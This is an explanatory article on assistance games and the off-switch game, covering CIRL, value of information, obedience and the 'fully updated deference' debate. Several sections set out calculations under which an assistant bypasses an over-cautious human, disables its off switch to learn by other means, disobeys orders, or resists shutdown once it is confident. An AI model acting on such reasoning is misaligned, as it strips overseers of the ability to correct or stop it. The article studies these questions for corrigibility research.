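# Small-scale algorithms for assistance games, and what they show about scaling

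## What an assistance game is and what it means to solve one

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI assistant work toward the same goal, but only the person knows what the goal is. The assistant receives the same reward as the person, so it has a reason to find out what the person wants. Researchers study these games as a possible basis for AI assistants and as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common practice of training a system to produce responses that human raters prefer.

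### A game with two dishes

A human walks into a kitchen wanting either soup or curry. The assistant does not know which, and gives each dish a probability of one half. The human fetches either onions or carrots. The assistant sees the ingredient and then cooks soup, cooks curry, or lays the table. The game then ends, and both players receive the same reward, the sum of one entry for the human's action and one for the assistant's.

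| Action | Human wants soup | Human wants curry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human fetches onions | 2 | 2 |
| Human fetches carrots | 1 | 0 |
| Assistant cooks soup | 4 | 0 |
| Assistant cooks curry | 0 | 4 |
| Assistant lays the table | 3 | 3 |

Onions go into both dishes, so they are better to fetch than carrots whichever dish the human wants. Carrots are somewhat useful in the soup and useless in the curry. Laying the table gives a guaranteed reward of 3, so cooking has a higher expected reward only if the assistant is more than 75% sure which dish the human wants.

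The dish the human wants is her *goal*, written θ (theta). The assistant's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each possible goal, and its starting belief is the *prior*. A *policy* is a player's full rule for choosing actions.

Now suppose the assistant can also ask which dish the human wants, that asking lowers the score by 0.5, and that she answers truthfully. Asking and then cooking the right dish scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, more than the 3 for laying the table. The best assistant therefore asks, even though nobody wrote a rule requiring it. This gain of 0.5 is the net value of the information. By a similar calculation, the assistant can do better by letting the human keep an off switch.

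### The definition

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game in general form. It has these parts:

- S, the set of states of the world, which both players see;
- Aᴴ and Aᴬ, the actions open to the human and to the assistant;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ after the two actions;
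- Θ, the set of possible goals θ;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), the shared reward, which depends on the goal;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior over starting states and goals, which both players know;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A starting state and a goal are drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees the goal, which stays fixed throughout the game. At each step, both players observe the state, act, and see each other's action. In the 2016 version, they act at the same time. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human acts first, as in the kitchen example.

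A pair of policies, πᴴ for the human and πᴬ for the assistant, has an expected return:

J(πᴴ, πᴬ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴬ; θ) ]

The sum runs over time steps from t = 0, and E averages over the prior, chance events in the world and any randomness in the policies. The assistant's policy may use the whole history of states and actions, but not θ or the rewards so far, since in many games it could work out θ from those rewards. The assistant is scored by the reward but has to infer what is rewarded from what the human does.

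### How the assistant reads an action

An ingredient is evidence about the dish only if the assistant has a *human model*, an assumption about how a human with a given goal would act. A common choice is the *Boltzmann-rational* human, who picks better actions with exponentially higher probability:

P(aᴴ | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, aᴴ; θ)) / Σₐ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Q is the total reward the human expects after an action, and the sum in the denominator runs over all her actions. β sets how reliably she chooses actions with high Q. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she takes a best action approaches 1. In the simplest human model that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use, she calculates Q as if she were alone, ignoring what the assistant will infer from her choice.

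Take β = 1 in the kitchen. A human who wants soup compares 2 for onions with 1 for carrots, and fetches carrots with probability e¹/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.27. If she wants curry the comparison is 2 against 0, and the probability of carrots is e⁰/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.12. Suppose the assistant sees carrots. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the action under that goal, and rescales so that the results sum to one:

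P(soup | carrots) = (0.5 × 0.27) / (0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.69

That is below 75%, so the assistant lays the table. If it had seen onions, its belief in soup would have dropped to 45%, and it would still have laid the table. In a longer game, the new belief is the prior for the next action. The assistant in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) updates its belief this way each time the human acts.

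With β = 2, the same carrots raise the belief in soup to 0.87, and the assistant should cook, so changing one number in the human model changes the decision. Assuming a more rational human does not always mean that the assistant learns more, though. A perfectly rational human who thinks only of her own task fetches onions for either dish, so the assistant learns no more from her than from a human who acts at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a grid-navigation task with a simulated human who was trying to teach. The reward lost by acting on the inferred goal instead of the true one was smallest when the learner assumed an intermediate level of rationality.

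### Two meanings of "solving"

The literature uses "solving an assistance game" for two different computations, and results about one do not automatically carry over to the other.

The more modest computation is to fix the human's policy and look for the assistant policy that maximizes J. That policy is called a *best response*, and Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) look for one in their Minecraft game in *AssistanceZero*. Fixing the human's policy in effect makes her part of the environment. The result is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the proof of this equivalence to work by Shah and colleagues from 2020. Fern and colleagues describe the POMDP as a set of ordinary decision problems, one for each goal, all with the same states. The assistant is in one of these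 problems without knowing which, and the human's actions give it evidence about which one it is.

When the human in the kitchen has β = 1 and asking is not an option, the best response is to lay the table every time, which gives J = 4.75.

A more ambitious computation is to optimize both policies together. The pair with the highest J is called an *optimal joint policy*. In the kitchen, the human fetches carrots if she wants soup and onions if she wants curry, and the assistant cooks accordingly. J rises to 5.5. When she wants soup, she loses a point on the ingredient but gains one from the assistant's cooking, so the total stays the same. The increase comes from when she wants curry, because the assistant now knows for certain that onions mean curry.

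The kitchen game is small enough to check every pair of policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which each round is much like the kitchen, with the human acting first and the assistant replying. It counts the pairs of policies without randomness as the number of human actions raised to the number of goals, times the number of assistant actions raised to the number of human actions. For the kitchen, that is 2² × 3² = 36.

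For games with many steps, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also turned the joint problem into a POMDP. They introduced a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the human a lookup table ("if soup, carrots; if curry, onions") and picks the assistant's action. The human applies the table to the goal, which only she knows. The coordinator is a single decision-maker whose hidden information is just θ, so the POMDP needs only |S| × |Θ| states. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief, not on the rest of the history. However, the number of choices available to the coordinator grows exponentially with the number of goals. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) aimed to reduce the resulting computation in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement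 Learning*.

The two computations can lead the assistant to different beliefs after the same action, because it has to assume a whole policy for the human to interpret what she does. If she chooses carrots, the assistant should assign a probability of 0.69 to her wanting soup if it assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and a probability of 1 if it assumes she is playing her half of the optimal pair.

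### Which guarantee goes with which solution

Mixing the halves of the two solutions shows what each one promises. The entries are values of J in the kitchen game:

| | Assistant always lays the table | Assistant cooks according to the ingredient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann-rational human, β = 1 | 4.75 | 4.05 |
| Human who signals with the ingredient | 4.50 | 5.50 |

If the real human acts as the model assumes and the prior is right, no assistant policy earns more reward on average than a best response. Doing nothing is normally an available policy, so under these conditions a best response does at least as well on average as no help. If either condition fails, it can leave the human worse off on average. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports simulations of humans who are still learning while the assistant helps them. An assistant with the correct model of that learning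 reduced losses for most of them, but one that modeled the human as a noisy expert could do worse than no assistant.

An assistant can also compute a best response to human models other than the Boltzmann model. *More Than Irrational* (2025) does this for people with biased beliefs, and its assistant has to track the person's changing cognitive state along with her hidden parameters. A richer model may fit real people better, but it also makes the POMDP larger.

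An optimal joint policy is a stronger solution, since no pair of policies does better, but it requires the human to play her half. In the table, an assistant that expects signals but is paired with the ordinary β = 1 human earns 4.05, which is 0.70 less than it would have earned by laying the table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal pair is the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns her goal, and they call programming both players to follow such a plan "clearly infeasible in reality".

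Two players who adapt to each other do not always arrive at the best pair of policies. For example, if the human always fetches onions and the assistant always lays the table, J is 5, half a point below the optimum, but neither can gain by changing alone. The human would lose a point by fetching carrots while the assistant ignores them, and the assistant learns nothing from onions that everybody fetches. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore treat coordination as a problem separate from computation. Over many rounds, their learning algorithms are guaranteed about 63% (exactly, 1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned, less a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. But the human has to run her own algorithm too, so this is a weak guarantee about what an assistant will do for a person who has never heard of it.

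Some of the behaviours that make these games interesting for safety need only a best response from the assistant. It asks questions and defers because it is uncertain and the human's behaviour carries information. But deliberate teaching needs a human who adapts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some games, once the assistant has learned to best-respond to a human who acts as though alone, the human does better by acting differently.

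### Where the framework comes from

The best-response version came first. At a conference in 2007, Fern and colleagues presented an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the person's goal. In 2010, Fern and Tadepalli named the class *hidden-goal Markov decision processes* in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. The longer 2014 article uses modest examples, such as the dishes someone might want to cook or the folder in which a computer user wants to save a file. In these models, the human is a fixed policy inside the environment. She reveals her goal by pursuing it and cannot choose to reveal it faster.

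Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the person as a player in the game. They started from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and saw two problems with using it to build helpful machines. First, the robot could adopt the person's reward function as its own, so that after watching someone reach for coffee each morning it would try to get coffee for itself. Second, a robot learns less about making coffee by watching a person do it efficiently than by having the person explain the steps and answer questions. The researchers called their two-player model *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), and "assistance game" later became the usual name.

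Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later proposed that AI research as a whole change its basic model. The usual design gives a machine a fixed objective to optimise. In Russell's model, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. The argument for this uncertainty is that it gives the machine a reason to listen when someone objects, which a machine certain of a wrong objective would lack.

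Researchers can check that claim exactly in small assistance games. In the kitchen example, the assistant asks because the calculation covers two goals, with a correct prior and a truthful human. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the earlier small-scale games as having around ten or fewer possible goals, while their own Minecraft game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. At that size any solution is approximate, and nobody can list the goals or say how probable each one is. The definition leaves open whether the assistant still asks and defers under those conditions. Asking won by half a point in the kitchen, so a solver whose estimates are off by more than that may never ask.

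## Why the assistant lets itself be switched off

A machine with a fixed objective usually cannot achieve it while switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem by considering an assistant that is unsure of the human's goal. If she reaches for the switch, the assistant learns that its plan was probably bad, just as it learns what she wants by asking whether she would like soup or curry. This gives it a reason to leave the switch working, and the paper works out when that reason exists and how strong it is.

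### The game and its inequality

Suppose an assistant is considering an action, such as booking a hotel room. Let U be what the action is worth to the human, on a scale where switching the assistant off is worth 0. The human knows U, while the assistant only has a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the switch, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
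- announce the action and wait, which yields U if the human allows it and 0 if she switches the assistant off.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(U, 0), and its average value is E[max(U, 0)]. If the assistant doesn't wait, it has to choose between acting and switching itself off without knowing U, and the better of the two is worth max(E[U], 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

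E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The difference between the two sides, Δ, is the assistant's incentive to wait. When E[U] is positive, the assistant would otherwise act, and Δ is the expected harm that the human would prevent. When E[U] is negative, the assistant would otherwise switch itself off, and Δ is the expected benefit that would be lost by doing so. Δ is positive whenever the assistant assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes, however confident it is.

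The assistant's incentive to wait for the user's approval can be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) goes through a hotel example from Stuart Russell. The assistant thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to its user, Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant waits, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5, so the incentive to wait drops from 8 to 0.5.

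The argument also holds only if the human's decision depends on U. Suppose only lightning could trip the switch, so the action goes ahead with some fixed probability q. The expected value of waiting is then q × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U], the value of acting, and 0, the value of switching off. An assistant that treated the human as a random event like this would gain nothing by waiting for her.

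A machine with a fixed objective has a belief that puts all its weight on one value of U. If the human is rational, waiting is as good as the best alternative, because she will decide as the machine would have. If there is any chance that she will decide wrongly, waiting is worse.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. The example raises the question of how reliable a person must be for an assistant to let them switch it off.

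Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε. If the assistant waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake. The two options compare as follows:

- waiting: 10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε)
- acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

When p is at least 0.5, acting is at least as good as switching off, so the assistant only has to compare acting with waiting. Waiting is better exactly when ε < 1 − p.

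| Confidence p | Value of acting | Value of waiting, ε = 0 | Value of waiting, ε = 0.1 | Waiting wins if ε is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 0.05 |

Since 1 − p is the probability that the assistant would be wrong to act, under the rule whoever is less likely to be wrong decides. An assistant that is 60% sure waits for a human who errs a third of the time. One that is 95% sure acts without consulting a human who errs a tenth of the time. The assistant defers less as it grows more confident, even if the human's reliability stays the same.

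A different calculation gives the same condition. Suppose the assistant waits, the human presses the switch, and the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The probability that the action was good is then pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)), which is below one half exactly when ε < 1 − p. So in this game the assistant waits only when a press would convince it that the action was probably bad. With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.6, the probability falls to 0.14, and the assistant agrees that it should stop. With p = 0.95 it falls only to 0.68, and the assistant would conclude that she had probably pressed the switch by mistake.

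The example assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally likely and that the good and bad outcomes are equally large. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions and show that the assistant's best option depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case.

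Their formula shows that the two kinds of mistake have very different effects. At p = 0.95, acting is worth 9. Waiting is worth 9.4 if the human wrongly allows 20% of bad actions but never blocks a good one, and only 7.6 if the human wrongly blocks 20% of good actions but never allows a bad one. A confident assistant therefore has reason to bypass an over-cautious supervisor, but not one who approves too much. The assistant should also tolerate more human error when the possible harm is greater. If a bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, the assistant at p = 0.95 should wait for a human whose overall error rate is as high as 0.34, up from 0.05.

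Mishearing the human has the same effect as a human error. Neth considers an assistant that sometimes hears Alice's "yes" as "no" or her "no" as "yes". In the first hotel example, waiting is still better if the assistant mishears up to 31% of her answers. In the second, where the assistant is already fairly sure she will like the hotel, the limit is about 1.2%.

*The Off-Switch Game* models human error with the Boltzmann rule. The human allows an action worth U to her with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), so she errs mostly when little is at stake. With β = 1, she misjudges an action worth 1 or −1 about 27% of the time, and an action worth 10 or −10 about once in 22,000 decisions. An assistant that assumes this model will bypass her on the smaller decision once it is 73% sure the action is good, but on the larger one only when it is more than 99.995% sure. This is reassuring if people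 really are much more reliable when the stakes are high, but a toddler is not.

If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can split the incentive into two parts:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the probability of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrides the assistant's best guess. The first term, which grows with the assistant's uncertainty, is what the assistant gains because the overrides are related to U. The second term is what it would expect to lose if they were random.

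Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how uncertain the assistant should be by simulating a population of customers, each of whom gives the assistant a noisy estimate of how much she values the action. The assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian calculation. Raising the uncertainty further strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

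### Orders the assistant can refuse

Once the assistant in the off-switch game chooses to wait, it has to accept the human's decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an assistant that hears an order before deciding whether to follow it. In each round the human orders one of several actions. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights are the human's hidden goal θ. The rounds are independent except that θ stays the same, so each order is evidence about what she will want later.

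Milli and colleagues compare this assistant with one that always obeys. *Obedience* is the probability that the assistant follows an order, and the *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward it earns on average than the obedient assistant. The best assistant calculates the average θ under its current belief and takes the action with the highest reward for that average. With a correct model, it never does worse on average than the obedient assistant. The two behave identically only if the human is rational, because a rational human's order is best under every θ that fits her orders so far. With any other human, the assistant can earn more by learning when to disobey.

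An assistant can start disobeying orders within days. Suppose it assumes that a human has a fixed favourite between soup and curry, and that she orders the wrong one 10% of the time. It starts by giving each dish a 50% chance of being her favourite. On the first two days she orders soup, and the assistant makes it. On the third day she orders curry. The odds are now 9 to 1 that soup is her favourite, so the assistant makes soup again. This is probably the right decision if her favourite really is fixed, but if she just felt like curry that day, the assistant has mistaken a change of mind for an error.

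Milli and colleagues run simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and a noisy human equivalent to β = 0.5 in the Boltzmann formula. Over time the autonomy advantage rises to its maximum, while obedience falls until the assistant follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one. The assistant has more to gain in the long run from a less rational human, but the gain takes longer because her orders are noisier evidence.

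The assistant loses its advantage over one that always obeys if its model leaves out enough of what the human cares about. In the simulations, an assistant with missing features disobeyed too often and could earn less than the obedient one. Irrelevant extra features were much less harmful, since they made the assistant more obedient and it still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features, using an assistant that acts on the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the θ under which the orders so far are most probable. After a single order, this assistant would choose the action the human ordered unless no possible θ makes that action the best one. It can obey every order for a trial period of, say, ten orders, and compare each with the action it would have chosen based on that order alone. If the two often differ, its list of features is probably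 incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check recovered much of the loss from missing features and caused no loss when the list was complete.

### Fully updated deference

In both models the assistant stops deferring once it has learned enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) object to assistance games as a route to safe AI for this reason, and call the problem *fully updated deference*. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

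The assistant defers to the human because she knows something about her goal that it doesn't. But it can also get that knowledge by asking questions or watching what she does. Once it has learned everything it can, a press of the switch gives it no new information, so it has no further reason to allow shutdown. A capable assistant can predict this, and it may do better by resisting shutdown now, finishing its learning, and pursuing whatever goal it ends up with.

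*The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that, in its model, the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the assistant might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide.

The ±10 example shows when this would happen. With p = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, waiting is worth 5. Suppose the assistant can instead disable the switch, study the human some other way, and then judge the action itself with an error rate of 2%. By the same formula, this is worth 10(0.6 − 0.02) = 5.8, so the assistant disables the switch. If the human never made mistakes, waiting would be worth 6 and the assistant would not disable the switch. The objection therefore applies when the assistant expects to become a better judge of the human's interests than she is.

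One reply is that this is harmless if the assistant has correctly learned what the human wants, because switching it off would then be a mistake by her own standards. Russell adds that an assistant could only become certain of a terrible goal if its prior ruled out the true one. In the post's example, the assistant considers only goals in which humans want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure about the colour, so asking about the colour doesn't help much. If the prior includes the true goal, Russell expects the assistant to act cautiously and ask permission for as long as it has more to learn. He also argues that a slightly wrong goal could be acceptable, since people who get 99.9% of the value they could have had would probably still be far better off than without the assistant.

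Yudkowsky answers that the assistant can stop listening before it is certain. It stops when it expects that further evidence won't be worth gathering, and then does whatever is best on average under its remaining uncertainty. He believes that every learning rule anyone can currently write down would end up far from human values at that point. He also thinks that even a rule that worked perfectly would not solve the problem the switch was meant to solve. Nobody would need to stop the resulting system, but if the programmers had made an error in the rule, the system would not let them fix it.

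An assistant that is certain it is right needs no correction if its confidence is justified, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where it isn't. Suppose the assistant believes it is right 99% of the time and the human errs 5% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it bypasses the switch. If it really is right 99% of the time, the human benefits. If it is right only 70% of the time, acting is worth 4 and waiting would have been worth 6.5, but the assistant still bypasses the switch because its calculation is the same.

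Building some self-doubt into the assistant can keep it deferring to the human for a while. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability that its judgement is no better than a coin toss. Its overall confidence falls from 99% to about 94%, which makes waiting for a human with a 5% error rate the better option again. But evidence can reduce this doubt, and once it drops below about 8%, the assistant goes back to bypassing the human. If the assistant interprets the evidence using a faulty model of the human, its doubt can shrink without its judgement improving.

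*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* traces the disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky to whether the assistant could end up with a wrong model of human goals that no evidence would correct. The off-switch game can't settle this, because it takes the prior and the human model as given. Yudkowsky's objection does establish that uncertainty about the goal can't serve as a backup if the learning process goes wrong, because that process determines how long the uncertainty lasts.

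*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead makes deference a separate part of the objective. Deference ranks above the task reward, as do terms for keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth and having little impact on the world. An assistant built this way doesn't need to be unsure of the human's goal to defer, so it still has a reason to defer after learning the goal. However, its designers have to specify deference correctly, whereas in the off-switch game deference was meant to follow from the assistant's uncertainty.

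### Preferences as messages

The original off-switch game doesn't explain where the assistant's belief about U comes from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models how the assistant forms that belief. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other player responds to the message. Here the message is a list of comparisons. In one example, the human wants to make a good risotto and reports that she prefers one amount of butter to another. The assistant uses these comparisons to estimate her utility for every possible amount, with a margin of uncertainty around each estimate. When it then considers a new recipe, it can make that recipe, stay with the best one she already knows, or defer to her.

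The human is *boundedly rational*, which in the basic version means that random noise affects her comparisons. She often confuses recipes that are nearly as good as each other, but rarely ones that are far apart. Benavoli and colleagues prove results for four cases:

| | Assistant is certain of her utility | Assistant is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational human | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
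| Boundedly rational human | Deferring is never optimal | Depends on the amounts of uncertainty and noise |

The results agree with *The Off-Switch Game*, but here the assistant's uncertainty is what remains after it has learned from data. The tie in the top left corner disappears if each message reduces the human's utility even slightly. Deferring takes one more message, so an assistant that is certain of her utility will then never defer, even to a rational human.

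Benavoli and colleagues also allow for options that the human can't rank. In one version, she can't tell two recipes apart if their values are close enough, and says that either would do. Deferring then has two possible values, and the assistant needs a rule for comparing them with the single value of its best alternative. Under a cautious rule, it defers only if the lower value is at least as good as that alternative, while a more permissive rule requires this only of the higher value. Two assistants with identical beliefs can therefore behave differently if their designers chose different rules.

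In another version, the human has several utilities that can conflict, as when one recipe tastes better and the other is healthier. One option is then clearly worse than another only if it scores lower on every utility. If the human is rational, deferring is never clearly worse than the alternatives. This guarantee is weaker than before because the alternatives may not be clearly worse than deferring either, in which case the result doesn't require the assistant to defer. The authors expect, but don't prove, that several utilities would be harder to learn than one, which would leave the assistant more uncertain and lead it to defer more often.

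In their simulations, whether the assistant deferred depended on how it stored its belief. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it, and had the assistant process them in four ways. Three of the methods kept track of uncertainty, with varying accuracy, and led to similar decisions. The fourth kept only the single most probable utility function, which the researchers treat as equivalent to using an ordinary neural network. With that method the assistant never deferred, and since the human and the data were the same for all four methods, the approximation alone had removed the behaviour.

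The maximum likelihood assistant studied by Milli and colleagues also keeps only one estimate, yet it nearly always follows its first order because it has already received the order and fitted its estimate to it. An assistant deciding whether to wait for an answer has to calculate what the answer might change, and with only one estimate it calculates that the answer would change nothing.

### What the game takes for granted

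The off-switch game centers on one decision. The assistant knows the probabilities and payoffs of its options, including how often the human errs. The human knows U exactly and sees the assistant's proposal, so the result needs to be re-examined for cases where each side has information the other lacks. The game also has only one assistant. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) analyzes a game with two, each unsure whether its best action depends on what the other does. For some combinations of beliefs, an assistant became more likely to ask for supervision as the human became less rational, the opposite of what happens with one assistant.

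The inequality also assumes that the assistant maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real systems will do either. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly should sometimes refuse free information. Designers might also prefer an assistant that gives extra weight to worst cases. Such an assistant can rationally avoid information too, because the evidence might mislead it. In either case, the assistant might not wait for the human even though she is rational and it is unsure what she wants.

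Finally, the switch always works, and once the assistant has chosen to wait, it can't take the decision back. In a longer task, the assistant may keep learning between choosing to leave the switch alone and the human reaching for it. If the human errs 10% of the time, an assistant that is 60% sure of its plan has good reason to leave the switch working. But if it has become 95% sure by the time she wants to press the switch, the same calculation favours stopping her.

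## When the assistant asks, waits or acts

An assistant that leaves its off switch working learns only whether to go ahead with its plan. In most tasks it could ask about more than that, and do other work while it waits for an answer. Asking a question changes the assistant's belief. As in the kitchen game, it is one more action with its own downside, and it needs no special rule.

### The price of a question

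Suppose the human has one of two goals, A or B. Helping with the right one is worth +10 and helping with the wrong one −10. Asking a question subtracts 2, for the human's time and the delay. Let p be the probability the assistant assigns to A, the more likely goal. If the assistant acts at once, it helps with A and expects 20p − 10, as in the off-switch example with the same payoffs. When p = 0.7, that is 4. If it asks first and the human always answers correctly, it expects 10 − 2 = 8, so it asks.

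The *value of information* is the amount by which an answer raises the expected reward, before subtracting the cost of getting it:

VOI = Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[R(a) | o] − maxₐ E[R(a)]

Here o runs over the possible answers and a over the ways of helping. At p = 0.7 the value of information is 10 − 4 = 6, and asking lowers the payoff by only 2, so the assistant asks. As the assistant grows more confident, an answer is less likely to change its mind, and the value of information falls. It reaches 2 at p = 0.9, and above that the assistant acts without asking.

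If the human's answers are right only 90% of the time, an assistant that follows them earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average, or 6 after subtracting 2 for the question. At p = 0.7 it should follow even an answer of B, because by Bayes' rule that answer raises its belief in B from 0.3 to about 0.79. Asking is still better than acting here, but the assistant should now stop asking once p reaches 0.8.

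| Belief p | Act at once | Ask, answers always right | Ask, answers right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The 7 in the bottom row is for an assistant that asks a question but doesn't use the answer. If it is 95% sure of A and the human says B, its belief in A drops only to 68%. It helps with A whatever she says, so the answer would have no value even without a penalty for asking. The assistant expects the same 9 as before, minus the penalty of 2.

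These figures assume the assistant can ask only one question. If it can ask again, and a wrong first answer doesn't make a wrong second answer more likely, it should do so after a reply of B. That reply leaves it 79% sure of B, just under the 80% at which asking is no longer worthwhile. The option of further questions raises the value of asking at p = 0.7 from 6 to about 6.2. But a human who has misunderstood the question will probably give the same wrong answer twice, and an assistant that treats her replies as independent will become too confident.

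How often the assistant asks depends heavily on the penalty its designers assign to a question. If answers are always correct and the penalty is c, it asks until its belief reaches 1 − c/20. If c is 0.2, it asks until it is 99% sure, and if c is 10 or more, it never has a reason to ask. An assistant that assumes a penalty of 0.2 when the real one is 2 will still ask when it is 95% sure. The human then ends up with 8, instead of the 9 she would have had on average if it had acted without asking.

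When asking carries no penalty, the answer can't lower the expected reward of a single decision-maker who updates correctly, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) describes a case that seems to contradict this theorem in games where the human and the assistant each see only part of the world. In the examples here, both players see everything except the goal, and the theorem holds for an assistant facing a human whose policy is fixed.

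### Making the crust before asking about the filling

Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for assistance games partly because they produce such plans, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In the paper's main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot's best plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants, and finish the pie. Shah, a DeepMind researcher, explained the argument in a TalkRL interview, *Rohin Shah* (2022).

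With the payoffs from the two-goal example and the three fillings equally likely, a guess is right a third of the time and worth 10/3 − 20/3 ≈ −3.3, which is worse than baking nothing. Asking is better, but Alice won't be back for an hour. Suppose the crust and the filling take an hour each, and each hour that Alice waits at home for her pie subtracts 1 from the payoff. A robot that does nothing until she arrives, asks, and then bakes the whole pie earns 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. A robot that has the crust ready when she arrives earns 10 − 2 − 1 = 7.

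The robot can only find this plan if, while still alone in the kitchen, it takes into account that it will know more later. It needs to predict that Alice will answer and work out what it would do for each possible answer, but it doesn't need to predict which one she will give.

The designers supplied the three possible fillings, the robot's ability to ask, and an Alice who knows what she wants and will say so. The solution added the order of the plan, which follows from maximizing reward. The solver is an idealization, though. Shah says on TalkRL that the paper sets out the mathematics and considers agents that are optimal for it, without going into how anyone would build one. The pie example therefore shows that postponing the choice is optimal in this game, but not whether a system trained by trial and error would learn to do it.

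*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies the waiting part by itself. In its *delayed specification assistance game*, the assistant can learn nothing about the goal until some time t, when the human reveals the entire reward function in one turn. Before then, the assistant has to choose actions that are reasonable on average and that leave it well placed to pursue whichever goal it is given. In symbols, it maximizes

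E[ Σᵢ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) ] + γᵗ E[ V\*(sₜ; θ) ]

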